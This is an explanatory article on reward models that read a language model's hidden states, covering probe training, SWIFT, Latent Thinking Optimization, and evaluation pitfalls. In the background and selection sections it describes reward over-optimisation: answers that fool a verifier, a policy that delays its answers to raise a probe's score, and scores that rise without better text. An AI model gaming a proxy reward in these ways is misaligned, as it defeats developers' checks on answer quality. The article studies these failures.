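# Reward models that read a language model's hidden states: how they are trained and used, and how optimising them fails

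## Background: from a correctness probe to a reward

A latent reward model is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and outputs a single number, an estimate of whether the answer in progress is correct. Developers can use this number as a reward to choose among several answers, to push the activations towards a higher score while the model is writing, or to train the model. The model already computes these activations when it produces an answer, so the estimate takes very little extra compute. Because the score is only an estimate, a search for high scores finds answers that the classifier overrates as well as good ones, and the overrated share tends to grow as the search intensifies.

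### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of overwriting it (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). The resulting vector at a given layer and token is called the hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the newest token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model draws the next token according to those scores, adds it to the text and repeats.

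The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) follows the widely used Llama design and has 32 layers, with hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. In a model of this size, a 300-token solution produces 9,600 hidden states, or about 39 million numbers. Many methods read only the last token's hidden state because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so no other token's hidden state can draw on the entire text.

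A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to hidden states in order to predict some property, leaving the language model itself unchanged. The simplest common form is

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is a hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers this probe has 4,097 parameters. The weights w also define a direction: moving h along w raises the score.

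A probe that predicts well shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as a correlational method. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) intervened on the hidden states. They fitted a probe to predict eventual success, took the 1% of coordinates that it weighted most heavily, and set them to zero in a single early layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four choices of layer, while zeroing random coordinates left it at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the chosen coordinates may simply be ones with unusually large values.

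### The training recipe

Training starts from questions with known answers. The developer samples several solutions to each question from the model, with enough randomness that they differ. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 8 solutions per question, and *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses 64. The developer then labels each solution correct (1) if its final answer matches the known answer and incorrect (0) if not. For programming tasks, a solution is correct if it passes the tests.

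These labels are easy to produce, but some are wrong. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still gets a 1. Automatic matching also rejects right answers in an unexpected format, so Li and Zhu had a language model recheck their labels. It changed the labels of 7,788 of about 255,000 solutions, all but 138 from incorrect to correct.

The developer stores the hidden states as the model writes, so the classifier can train on them without running the model again. One solution yields thousands of vectors, which the developer has to reduce to a manageable input. A probe may take just one, such as the state at the last token. Li and Zhu keep one vector for each reasoning step and feed the sequence to a two-layer network, which averages its outputs into a single score. The choice made little difference on grade-school problems, where picking the best of eight solutions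 gave 86.1% accuracy with the last state alone and 86.3% with the whole sequence.

The usual training objective is binary cross-entropy. For M labelled solutions, with label y and predicted probability p for each,

L = −(1/M) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ].

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given solution. Suppose a correct solution has a raw score of 2 and an incorrect one has a raw score of 0.5. The function σ converts these scores to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.62. The correct solution contributes −log 0.88 = 0.13 and the incorrect one −log(1 − 0.62) = 0.97, for an average loss of 0.55. Most of the loss comes from the incorrect solution, which the classifier rates as more likely correct than not, so training mainly lowers that solution's score. If the score fell to −1, the incorrect solution would contribute 0.31 and the average loss would be 0.22.

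### From text verifiers to latent rewards

The sampling and labelling steps in this recipe come from classifiers that read text. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled them by final answer, and trained a second language model, the verifier, to predict the label from the written solution. At test time they sampled another 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score, a procedure now known as best-of-N (here, N = 100). Using best-of-N, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered in a single attempt. Accuracy improved up to 400 candidates and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a search of that size starts to find solutions that fool the verifier.

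Research on reading hidden states began separately from reward modelling, with attempts to detect truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fitted a probe without labels. They wrote out each yes-or-no question once with "yes" and once with "no", and looked for a direction in the hidden states along which the probabilities of the two versions being true added up to one without both being a half. The probe classified 71.2% of examples correctly on average, against 67.2% for the model's own output probabilities and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used 6,084 labelled true and false sentences about six topics. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, and its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the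 language model. Asking one of the models directly, with a few worked examples, did little better than chance.

Those probes classified short statements. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) combined the two lines of work. They sampled five answers per problem and trained a classifier on the sequence of hidden states that accompanied each answer. They called the classifier a "latent reward model" and used its output to decide which sequences to keep.

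Reading activations instead of text is attractive mainly because it takes less computation. A text verifier must process every candidate again from the first token. Li and Zhu's classifier has 2 to 3.4 million parameters and reuses activations the generator has already computed, so scoring a candidate takes roughly a hundred-thousandth of the arithmetic that a 7-billion-parameter text reward model needs. The classifier nearly matched that model on grade-school problems, but the text model did better on harder sets, especially on competition problems.

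Reward models that read hidden states also need less training data. Guo and colleagues trained on 48,000 solutions per dataset, while the text reward models they compared against had used between 160,000 and 1.5 million responses. This is partly because the generator has already processed the text. When Li and Zhu trained a text classifier of similar size from scratch on the same solutions, it could barely rank them. That comparison puts the text classifier at a disadvantage, since it must learn to process language from a few hundred problems.

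However, the classifier is tied to one particular network. Its input layer has to match the width of the generator's hidden states, which is 2,048 numbers for the smallest model Li and Zhu used and 5,120 for the largest. The same coordinate may not mean the same thing in two networks, even if they have equal width. The classifier may therefore need refitting whenever the generator changes. Unlike a text verifier, which can score anyone's writing, it also needs access to the generator's internals, which commercial text interfaces do not provide.

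### Pooled AUROC and within-question ranking

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct sample scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Most papers pool the samples from all questions, so a probe can get a high AUROC by telling easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help select among answers to the same question.

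Suppose a probe detects only whether a question is easy. It gives 0.9 to each of two correct answers to an easy question, and 0.2 to both a correct and an incorrect answer to a hard question. There are three ways to pair a correct answer with the incorrect one. The correct answer scores higher in two pairs and ties in the third, which counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is 2.5/3, or 0.83. Yet the scores don't help choose between the answers to the hard question, the only one where the choice matters. If the probe gave the incorrect answer 0.3, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.67, but choosing the higher-scoring answer to the hard question would return the wrong one every time.

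Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts this into a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC,

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs whose two members answer the same question. In the example λ is one third. In a test with 1,000 questions and ten answers to each, it is at most one in a thousand, so the pooled figure measures almost nothing except the ranking of questions. With one answer per question it is exactly zero.

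Bulut found this gap after rebuilding a published type of probe that reads the first four tokens of a solution, using public data with 256 solutions to each mathematics problem. The probe scored 0.849 pooled, but 0.496 within problems, measured on the 22 problems with a sufficient mix of correct and incorrect solutions. Bulut also scored 192,000 solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1 without looking at the solutions themselves, using only how often the *other* attempts at the same problem had succeeded, which gave 0.873. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in scores computed from a model's token probabilities. In all five models they tested, the scores separated questions better than they separated answers to one question.

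Four tokens give a probe very little information, and probes that read later do better. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, read the state just before the final answer to factual questions and measured a within-question AUROC of 0.650 for one model and 0.637 for another. Choosing the top-scored answer worked about as well as choosing the most frequent one. Li and Zhu obtained 0.71 on grade-school mathematics. With a 4-billion-parameter model that deliberates at length before answering, they reached 0.884 on a harder set by reading only the part after the deliberation, against 0.672 when they read everything. Hidden states therefore carry some signal for choosing between answers to the same question, but its strength depends heavily on where the probe reads, and it can't be determined from a pooled AUROC.

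The training objective also matters, because a probe can lower its cross-entropy by learning to tell easy questions from hard ones. Li and Zhu replaced cross-entropy with a loss that depends only on score differences between correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so anything common to all the answers cancels out. Within-question AUROC on grade-school problems rose from 0.687 to 0.718. However, Guo and colleagues compared several losses for their own scorer and found that cross-entropy performed best on average.

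Even when a probe can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, its signal may rest on something other than correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with a baseline that used only weighted word counts from the same stretch of text. Across 237 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair addressed the same question, the word counts identified the correct answer 76% of the time and the probe 71%. In 78% of the pairs, the correct answer stated its result later than the incorrect one. Timing is harmless as a statistical clue but worthless as a training target, because a model can delay its answer without improving it.

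### Selecting, steering and training

The learned score is a proxy reward, and the actual quality of the answers is the true reward. Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy so far that it keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, as Cobbe and colleagues found beyond 400 candidates. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on, such as another subject, longer solutions, or even a different sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness). For this reason, Xi and colleagues selected their probe again after raising the temperature. Optimisation also causes distribution shift, because it favours answers that were rare among the training samples, where the probe had the fewest examples to learn from.

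Selection is the mildest use of the score. Best-of-N samples N answers from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score, so it returns only answers the model could already write. It can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of N. If the model writes an answer that the score overrates once in a million samples, best-of-16 returns that answer at most 16 times in a million runs.

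Steering removes that limit. The developer alters the hidden states while the model is writing, for instance by replacing h with h + αw for some step size α. The raw score of the simple probe above then rises by α times the squared length of w, regardless of h or whether the answer improves. A large step can also create a vector that no ordinary text would produce, where the probe has no training examples.

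In training, the developer adjusts the weights of the model, called the policy, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Pressure on the score builds up over many updates, and each update reinforces whatever raised the score, including irrelevant habits such as answering late. The ordering of methods by pressure is only a tendency, since selection with a very large N can put more pressure on the score than a tiny steering step. Unlike selection, training also changes the hidden states with every update if the probe reads the same network that is learning, so the score can rise while the text of the answers stays the same.

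## A linear scorer for choosing among sampled answers: SWIFT

SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique) is a small scorer that reads the hidden states of every token in an answer and outputs one number, which best-of-N sampling uses to choose among answers. *Reward Inside the Model*, a 2025 workshop paper by Guo, Wu and Yu, presented a first version called ELHSR. Guo and colleagues then tested the method on six kinds of question, with up to 64 candidate answers per question. SWIFT has at most about 300,000 parameters, but it usually picked better answers than text reward models with 7 to 13 billion.

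### The pilot

Guo and colleagues first tested whether a linear method could tell from hidden states whether a solution was correct. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 3,000 problems from the MATH collection of competition problems. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a solution to get one vector of 4,096 numbers. They reduced each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then found the weighted sum of those 50 numbers that best separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. Accuracy on held-out problems was about 80% at every layer. LDA overfitted when used without PCA.

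In the main experiment the same model solved 47.2% of MATH problems in a single attempt, so always guessing "incorrect" would be right about 53% of the time. The pilot's 80% is clearly better, but it is pooled across questions, so a classifier can reach it partly by identifying hard questions. The flat curve across layers also suggests this. The earliest layers encode little more than which words are present, so some of their 80% probably comes from topic and vocabulary, which vary more between questions than between two answers to the same question.

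### The gated average

For each token t, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector h_t. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers plus the initial token vector, so h_t contains 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 numbers. One linear map turns it into two numbers:

a_t = u·h_t + c and r_t = v·h_t + d,

where u and v are lists of learned weights and c and d are learned constants. The second number, r_t, is the token's reward. The first sets a gate, g_t = σ(a_t), which lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the token counts. The score of the whole answer is the gated average

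R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t,

with a tiny floor under the denominator to prevent division by zero. For Llama-3.1-8B this comes to 270,338 parameters. Training minimises binary cross-entropy, with σ(R) as the predicted probability that the answer is correct.

For example, an answer might have three tokens with rewards 4, 1 and −2, and gate inputs a_t of −3, 0 and 3. The gates are then 0.047, 0.5 and 0.953, which sum to 1.5. The weighted rewards are 0.19, 0.5 and −1.91, which sum to −1.22, so R = −1.22/1.5 = −0.81 and σ(R) = 0.31. A plain average of the three rewards would be 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. The gated score is negative because the last token has almost two thirds of the weight and the first has only 3%.

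Since R is an average, an answer does not score higher merely for being longer. The gates also improve selection. On MATH, accuracy averaged over all settings was 57.5% with them and 54.8% without. The training loss mattered less, since a loss that compares a correct answer with an incorrect one gave 57.0%.

### Results on six test sets

Guo and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B as generators. For each dataset, they took 6,000 training questions, sampled 8 solutions to each, and held out 500 questions for testing. The datasets were MATH, GSM8K (grade-school word problems), AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra), Imbue Code Comprehension (questions about what code does), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage) and CoinFlip (tracking whether a coin is still heads up).

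Guo and colleagues compared SWIFT with six published text reward models. They also fine-tuned one of the six, Eurus-7B, on the same questions and solutions as SWIFT. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, averaged over the three generators and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

| Scorer | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT | Imbue code | HellaSwag | CoinFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
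| Eurus-7B | 51.0 | 84.8 | 46.5 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 72.0 |
| Skywork-8B | 52.9 | 85.4 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 66.8 |
| Starling-7B | 46.7 | 77.2 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 62.0 | 58.8 |
| Ultra-13B | 50.1 | 82.9 | 61.6 | 54.3 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| RLHFlow-8B | 51.1 | 75.2 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 71.8 | 71.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 49.8 | 70.6 | 60.1 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 34.4 |
| Eurus-7B, fine-tuned | 51.1 | 88.4 | 67.9 | 63.7 | 77.8 | 93.2 |
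| SWIFT | 57.5 | 89.0 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 80.8 | 93.3 |

Best-of-N accuracy avoids the pooling problem because it improves only if the scorer can rank answers to the same question. On MATH, SWIFT's accuracy, averaged over the three generators, was 54.3% at N = 4, 58.5% at N = 16 and 59.7% at N = 64, compared with 45.7% for a single answer. Its widest lead was on code comprehension with Llama-3.1-8B at N = 16, where it reached 84.0% and the next best scorer reached 71.4%. In the description of their code release, *SWIFT*, Guo and colleagues report a 12.7% advantage over Eurus-7B on MATH, which is a relative improvement equal to 6.5 percentage points.

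Outside CoinFlip, where SWIFT and the fine-tuned Eurus scored almost the same, a competitor beat SWIFT in 4 of 45 settings and tied with it in 3. The fine-tuned Eurus scored higher twice on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B (91.2% against 89.6% at N = 16, and 91.0% against 90.6% at N = 64) and once on HellaSwag with Llama-3.2-3B (76.2% against 75.8% at N = 16). The largest of the four gaps was on AQuA-RAT with Llama-3.1-8B at N = 64, where Skywork scored 79.2% and SWIFT 77.0%.

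### A specialist against generalists

The six published models were at a disadvantage. Guo and colleagues trained eighteen SWIFT models, one for each pairing of test set and generator, on the same kind of solutions each would later rank. The published models had to score solutions from all eighteen pairings without adjustment. Some had also been trained for a different task. Starling, for instance, learned to predict which answers GPT-4 would prefer. However, the developers of four of the six had already used MATH and GSM8K in training and evaluation.

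Some of SWIFT's lead may also come from rejecting badly formatted answers, which raises measured accuracy without assessing the reasoning. The AQuA-RAT prompt requires the final letter to be inside a "boxed" command and states that anything else counts as wrong. Generation also stops at 1,024 tokens, which cuts some solutions off before they reach an answer. A scorer trained on the resulting labels can learn to treat unboxed or unfinished solutions as failures, whereas a general-purpose reward model isn't trained to treat a missing box that way.

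The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuned Eurus, because it trained on the same data as SWIFT. Fine-tuning Eurus cut SWIFT's lead from 21.3 points to 0.1 on CoinFlip, from 4.2 to 0.6 on GSM8K, and from 26.3 to 4.9 on AQuA-RAT. Much of SWIFT's apparent advantage on those datasets therefore came from its training data rather than from reading hidden states. SWIFT still led the fine-tuned Eurus by 8.0 points on code comprehension and by 6.4 on MATH.

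The MATH result is odd, though, because fine-tuning raised Eurus's score by only 0.1 points. Eurus had already trained on MATH, so it may have had little left to learn. Guo and colleagues also updated only a small set of added weights, not the whole model. They trained Eurus on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, while SWIFT trained on individual solutions. A text model fine-tuned more thoroughly might do better.

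The benchmark *JudgeBreak* shows a similar pattern for subjective qualities such as good creative writing. Across 95 evaluation settings, probes on the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter model picked the better of two texts 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or untuned GPT-5.4 judge. The probes came first in only 43 of the 95 settings, and optimising the GPT-5.4 judge's prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks.

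Guo and colleagues also do not compare SWIFT with majority voting, which returns the most frequent of the 64 answers and requires no training. Xi and colleagues found that majority voting did about as well as their probe on factual questions. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026) includes this comparison for Clue, another verifier that reads hidden states. Clue subtracts the hidden state at the start of the reasoning from the one at the end, then checks whether the difference is closer to the average for correct solutions or for incorrect ones. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a vote among 64 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on 56.7% of problems, and a vote among the 16 answers that Clue ranked highest was right on 70.0%. The gain is only four of the competition's 30 problems, but it suggests that selecting answers by their hidden states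 can make a vote more accurate.

### Fewer layers, output scores only, and mixed scorers

SWIFT can be about as accurate on average when it uses only a few layers. Guo and colleagues trained a version for Llama-3.1-8B on layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 only, which cut the parameters to about an eighth. Its average accuracy over the three mathematics sets was 74.5%, against 74.6% for the full version. It was less accurate on MATH at N = 64 (60.0% against 62.6%) and more accurate on GSM8K (92.0% against 90.6%). They add in the notes to the *SWIFT* code that the last four layers alone can give strong results. These findings and the flat curve in the pilot suggest that the layers contain largely the same information about correctness.

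Another version uses logits instead of hidden states. Logits are the scores that the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. Average accuracy fell to 52.8% on MATH, 85.8% on GSM8K and 69.9% on AQuA-RAT, roughly level with Skywork and three to five points below the full SWIFT. The model computes its logits from the last layer's hidden state, so they cannot contain any information that state lacks. The drop in accuracy suggests either that earlier layers add useful information or that the same information is harder to extract from logits. Guo and colleagues propose this version for commercial models that expose their logits, but they tested it only on their three open generators.

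Guo and colleagues also combined SWIFT with text reward models in two ways. One rescales each scorer's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates and averages the two. The other ranks the candidates by each scorer and picks the one whose worse rank is best, so an answer ranked third by both scorers beats one ranked first by SWIFT and tenth by the text model. Combining the scorers helped on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, especially with many candidates, but made little difference on MATH, where the text models were much weaker than SWIFT. The ranking rule should offer some protection against over-optimisation, because an answer that exploits a flaw in one scorer still has to rank well with the other, but they did not test this directly.

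SWIFT takes little compute only if the developer keeps the hidden states as the generator produces each solution. To save memory, an option in the published training code discards them and runs each solution through the generator again. The scorer is still tiny, but the second pass through the large model adds compute.

### Accuracy as N grows

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the scorer's errors, so accuracy can fall as N grows. Guo and colleagues' results include several declines in accuracy, with different causes.

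| Scorer | Test set | Generator | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-13B | MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 44.6 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| Starling-7B | MATH | Ministral-8B | 53.8 | 50.2 | 47.0 |
| Eurus-7B | AQuA-RAT | Ministral-8B | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | CoinFlip | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 40.4 | 15.2 |
| SWIFT | MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 49.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 |

Ultra's accuracy on MATH rises and then falls, dropping from 47.4% at N = 16 to 44.4% at N = 64. It stays above the 39.0% accuracy of a single Llama-3.2-3B answer at every N in the table. Over-optimisation produces this pattern when a score ranks typical answers sensibly but misranks the very highest scorers. This one row is thin evidence, however. The drop is a net loss of 15 questions out of 500, which chance could easily explain if more than about 56 questions changed between right and wrong. Starling's decline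 on MATH is more convincing, with a net loss of 34 questions between N = 4 and N = 64. Its accuracy starts slightly above the 51.0% of a single Ministral answer and ends below it.

Math-Shepherd fails differently on CoinFlip, where it tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. Accuracy falls steadily towards zero as candidates are added, whereas a score unrelated to correctness would leave it at the single-answer level. Right answers were available, since RLHFlow reached 99.4% by choosing among the same 64 candidates. Eurus does the same on AQuA-RAT with Ministral, where a random answer is right 56.6% of the time but the answer Eurus scores highest of four is right only 48.4% of the time.

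Sampling fewer candidates (a lower N) would help with a score like Ultra's. With Math-Shepherd on CoinFlip, accuracy already falls between 4 and 16 candidates and more sampling lowers it further, so the score itself has to be fixed. After fine-tuning on Ministral's own solutions, Eurus scored 71.2%, 71.8% and 71.0% on AQuA-RAT, so it had ranked worse answers above better ones largely because they were unlike its training data. Probes that read hidden states have the same problem on unfamiliar data.

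SWIFT's accuracy on MATH falls once, from 54.6% to 53.6% with Llama-3.2-3B. This is a net loss of five questions out of 500, and the standard error of an accuracy near 54% on that many questions is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. If only five results changed, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time. If other changes cancelled out, a net loss of five would be even less surprising. The fall is therefore no evidence of over-optimisation. The results also don't rule out a decline at larger N, because the experiments stop at 64 candidates, and going from 16 to 64 raised SWIFT's average accuracy on MATH by only about one point.

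### Which tokens and coordinates carry the signal

Guo and colleagues multiplied each token's gate by its reward to see which tokens affected SWIFT's score. In nine worked examples, the largest products were for numbers, mathematical symbols, the words "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends the model's turn. In one GSM8K problem, Llama-3.1-8B answered that a download would take 100 minutes, when the correct answer was 160. The product was −10.55 for the number 100 and −18.69 for the end marker, and the final score was −7.14.

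The hidden state at a token matters more to SWIFT than the token itself. The same kinds of token contribute positively in answers that it scores highly and negatively in answers that it scores poorly, so it is not simply rewarding the word "boxed". The end marker is a natural place to read because its hidden state can draw on the entire solution and could reflect whether the solution is complete and properly formatted. In one AQuA-RAT example, the model kept recounting arrangements of coloured cones and stopped at 5,184, which was not among the options, without boxing a letter. The end marker contributed −73.29 to the score. We cannot tell from nine examples whether SWIFT was responding to the bad reasoning or to the missing letter.

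This concentration on a few tokens matters little when choosing among finished answers. It would matter more if a developer optimised the hidden states directly, because changing the state at one token with a large gate weight could greatly change the answer's score.

Xu and colleagues tested how many of a hidden state's coordinates are needed to predict eventual success. They trained a small two-layer network to estimate the chance of success at each token, moving each estimate towards the next one and the last estimate towards the actual result. They then removed the input coordinates with the smallest weights and measured the network's AUROC using the rest. The AUROC barely changed even when less than 1% of the coordinates were left, a few dozen out of several thousand. The result held for several model families, and on coding and instruction-following tasks as well as mathematics.

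These few coordinates gave an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks when read before the model had written anything. Question length alone gave 0.62, and did better than the coordinates for the smallest model. When the coordinates were read at the last token of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8. But Xu and colleagues sampled only one answer per question, so all these figures measure how well the probe separates questions. They may have found a signal for question difficulty, while SWIFT needs one that distinguishes between answers to the same question. The pruning also shows only that a few coordinates are enough, and the others may carry the same information.

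When Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of these coordinates, accuracy fell steeply. This is stronger evidence that the coordinates matter, though not necessarily as a reward signal. Zeroing coordinates selected by a probe for predicting the next token had no such effect. In one layer, zeroing the success probe's top 1% lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40.2 points but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. The model could be using these coordinates to judge its progress, but it could instead be using them in any long calculation, where one corrupted step can ruin the later ones. Xu and colleagues add that probes trained on different samples may not select the same coordinates.

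In the same study, Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution changes the model's success rate, which is closer to what selection requires. To label a paragraph, they had the model finish the solution many times from just before it and many times from just after it, then subtracted the first success rate from the second. If 40% of attempts succeeded from before the paragraph and 90% from after it, the label was about +0.5. They used the probe to guide a search that generated four candidates at each step and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice among the four and 65.0% for a majority vote. The gain over random choice was 2.3 points for one model and about 8 for each of the others. The margin may be smaller on new questions,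 because Xu and colleagues trained the probe on questions from the same benchmark and read it at the best-performing layer.

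## Sampling better chains of hidden states: Latent Thinking Optimization

Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO) samples several sequences of hidden states from a model, scores each with a trained classifier, and picks one at random, with odds that rise steeply with the score. A parameter, β, sets how strongly the choice favours high scores, whereas SWIFT's best-of-N rule always returns the top candidate. Du and colleagues, who presented LTO at ICLR 2026, designed it for Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same layers many times for each token. It helped more when they applied it to ordinary language models.

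### A model that repeats its layers

Most language models pass each token through a fixed stack of layers once. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn so that a block in the middle of the stack can run any number of times. Two layers, the prelude P, first turn the input tokens x into vectors e. A block R of four layers then runs in a loop, and two final layers, the coda C, turn the last state into probabilities p for the next token:

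e = P(x), s_0 = random noise, s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)) for i = 1, …, r, and p = C(s_r).

Each state s_i has 5,280 numbers per token. The block takes e as input again on every pass, so each pass depends directly on the question. With r = 32 repeats, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight distinct ones.

During training, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of repeats at random around a mean of 32, so the same model can run with more or fewer repeats. With eight worked solutions in the prompt, Huginn solved none of the GSM8K arithmetic problems after one repeat and 34.8% after 32.

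The loop does not replace written reasoning, however. Huginn still writes one token at a time, and by default it starts the loop from new noise for each token. When Lu, Yang and colleagues (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, 2025) told the model to give only the final answer, it solved 4.9% of GSM8K problems with 32 repeats of the loop and 4.6% with 256, compared with 24.9% when it could write out its steps.

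In Du and colleagues' experiments, Huginn was almost certainly writing out its steps, so the hidden states reflect the written reasoning as well as the looping. Their baseline GSM8K accuracy of 32.6% is far too high for Huginn when it writes only final answers, and it is exactly what Geiping and colleagues measured in one of their runs with eight worked solutions in the prompt.

It is unclear how much step-by-step reasoning happens inside the loop. Du and colleagues used the coda to convert intermediate states into digits on simple arithmetic questions. For (3 × 2) + 1, the top digit was 6, the intermediate result, after 32 and 48 repeats, and 7 after 64. For (8 − 2) + 2, the top digit stayed at 6 and never reached 8. This looks like calculation in stages, but Lu and colleagues found little sign of the same pattern in 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly. On average, the final result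 ranked above the intermediate one almost from the start.

### A classifier that reads 32 averaged states

A 100-token answer with 32 repeats produces 3,200 states. Du and colleagues average them over the tokens, which leaves 32 vectors, one for each repeat. The first vector, for instance, is the average of every token's state after one repeat. A two-layer Transformer, the same kind of network as the language model, reads the vectors in order of repeat, so the sequence doesn't follow the written argument. The classifier averages the Transformer's outputs and converts the result into a probability that the answer is correct.

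Du and colleagues followed the usual training recipe, sampling five answers to each question and starting each answer from different noise. For MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks with only 374 training problems, they sampled 50 answers per problem. This gave about 37,000 labelled samples for GSM8K, 19,000 for MBPP, 49,000 for CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and 177,000 for SVAMP (grade-school word problems).

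The classifier has the same width as Huginn, and its dimensions imply about 600 million parameters, roughly 2,000 times as many as SWIFT has, although Du and colleagues describe it as lightweight. It still runs quickly because it processes only 32 vectors per answer. Other configurations performed about as well, so a much smaller network might be enough.

The table shows the classifier's AUROC on test questions when it averages over all the tokens of an answer, or only over the first or last ten.

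| Tokens averaged | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.742 | 0.980 | 0.595 | 0.742 |
| Last 10 | 0.863 | 0.987 | 0.644 | 0.773 |
| All | 0.884 | 0.987 | 0.671 | 0.807 |

On GSM8K, the first ten tokens are much less informative than the last ten, as expected if the model is still working towards its answer. On SVAMP, they are almost as informative as the whole answer. The most likely explanation is that the classifier detects which questions Huginn can solve. These AUROCs pool all questions, and in a test with 20 samples for each of 1,000 SVAMP questions, Huginn got 940 of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. At most about one in 17,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer would come from the same question, so the AUROC barely reflects how well the classifier ranks answers to the same question. The test may also be easy,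 since SVAMP's creators made its problems by varying a set of seed problems, and many test questions probably closely resemble questions in the training data.

Du and colleagues also compared the geometry of correct and incorrect samples. The states of correct samples had higher entropy and a lower effective rank, which they interpret as more information and less noise. That interpretation is shaky because both numbers measure how evenly the states of an answer's tokens spread across different directions, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to the largest directions. The effective rank also cannot exceed the number of tokens, so it partly reflects the length of the answer. And because the comparison pools all questions, some of the difference may again come from how hard the questions are.

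### The exponentially weighted policy

LTO looks for a new distribution π over sequences of hidden states z that scores well without moving far from the model's original distribution π_ref. For a question x and the classifier's score r(x, z), it maximises

average of r(x, z) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average under π of log(π(z)/π_ref(z)). It is zero if the two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more, so β sets how strongly π is penalised for differing from the original model.

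The solution follows from a short argument. At the best π, moving a little probability from one sequence to another must leave the objective unchanged. This requires r(x, z) − β log(π(z)/π_ref(z)) to have the same value for every sequence. Rearranging gives

π(z) = π_ref(z) × exp(r(x, z)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each sequence keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

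It is hard to compute π_ref(z) for a sequence of hidden states, so Du and colleagues use an accept-or-reject procedure that avoids it:

1. Sample N sequences from the unchanged model, score them all, and note the highest score, r_max.
2. Pick one of the N at random, each with equal probability.
3. Accept it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). Otherwise return to step 2.

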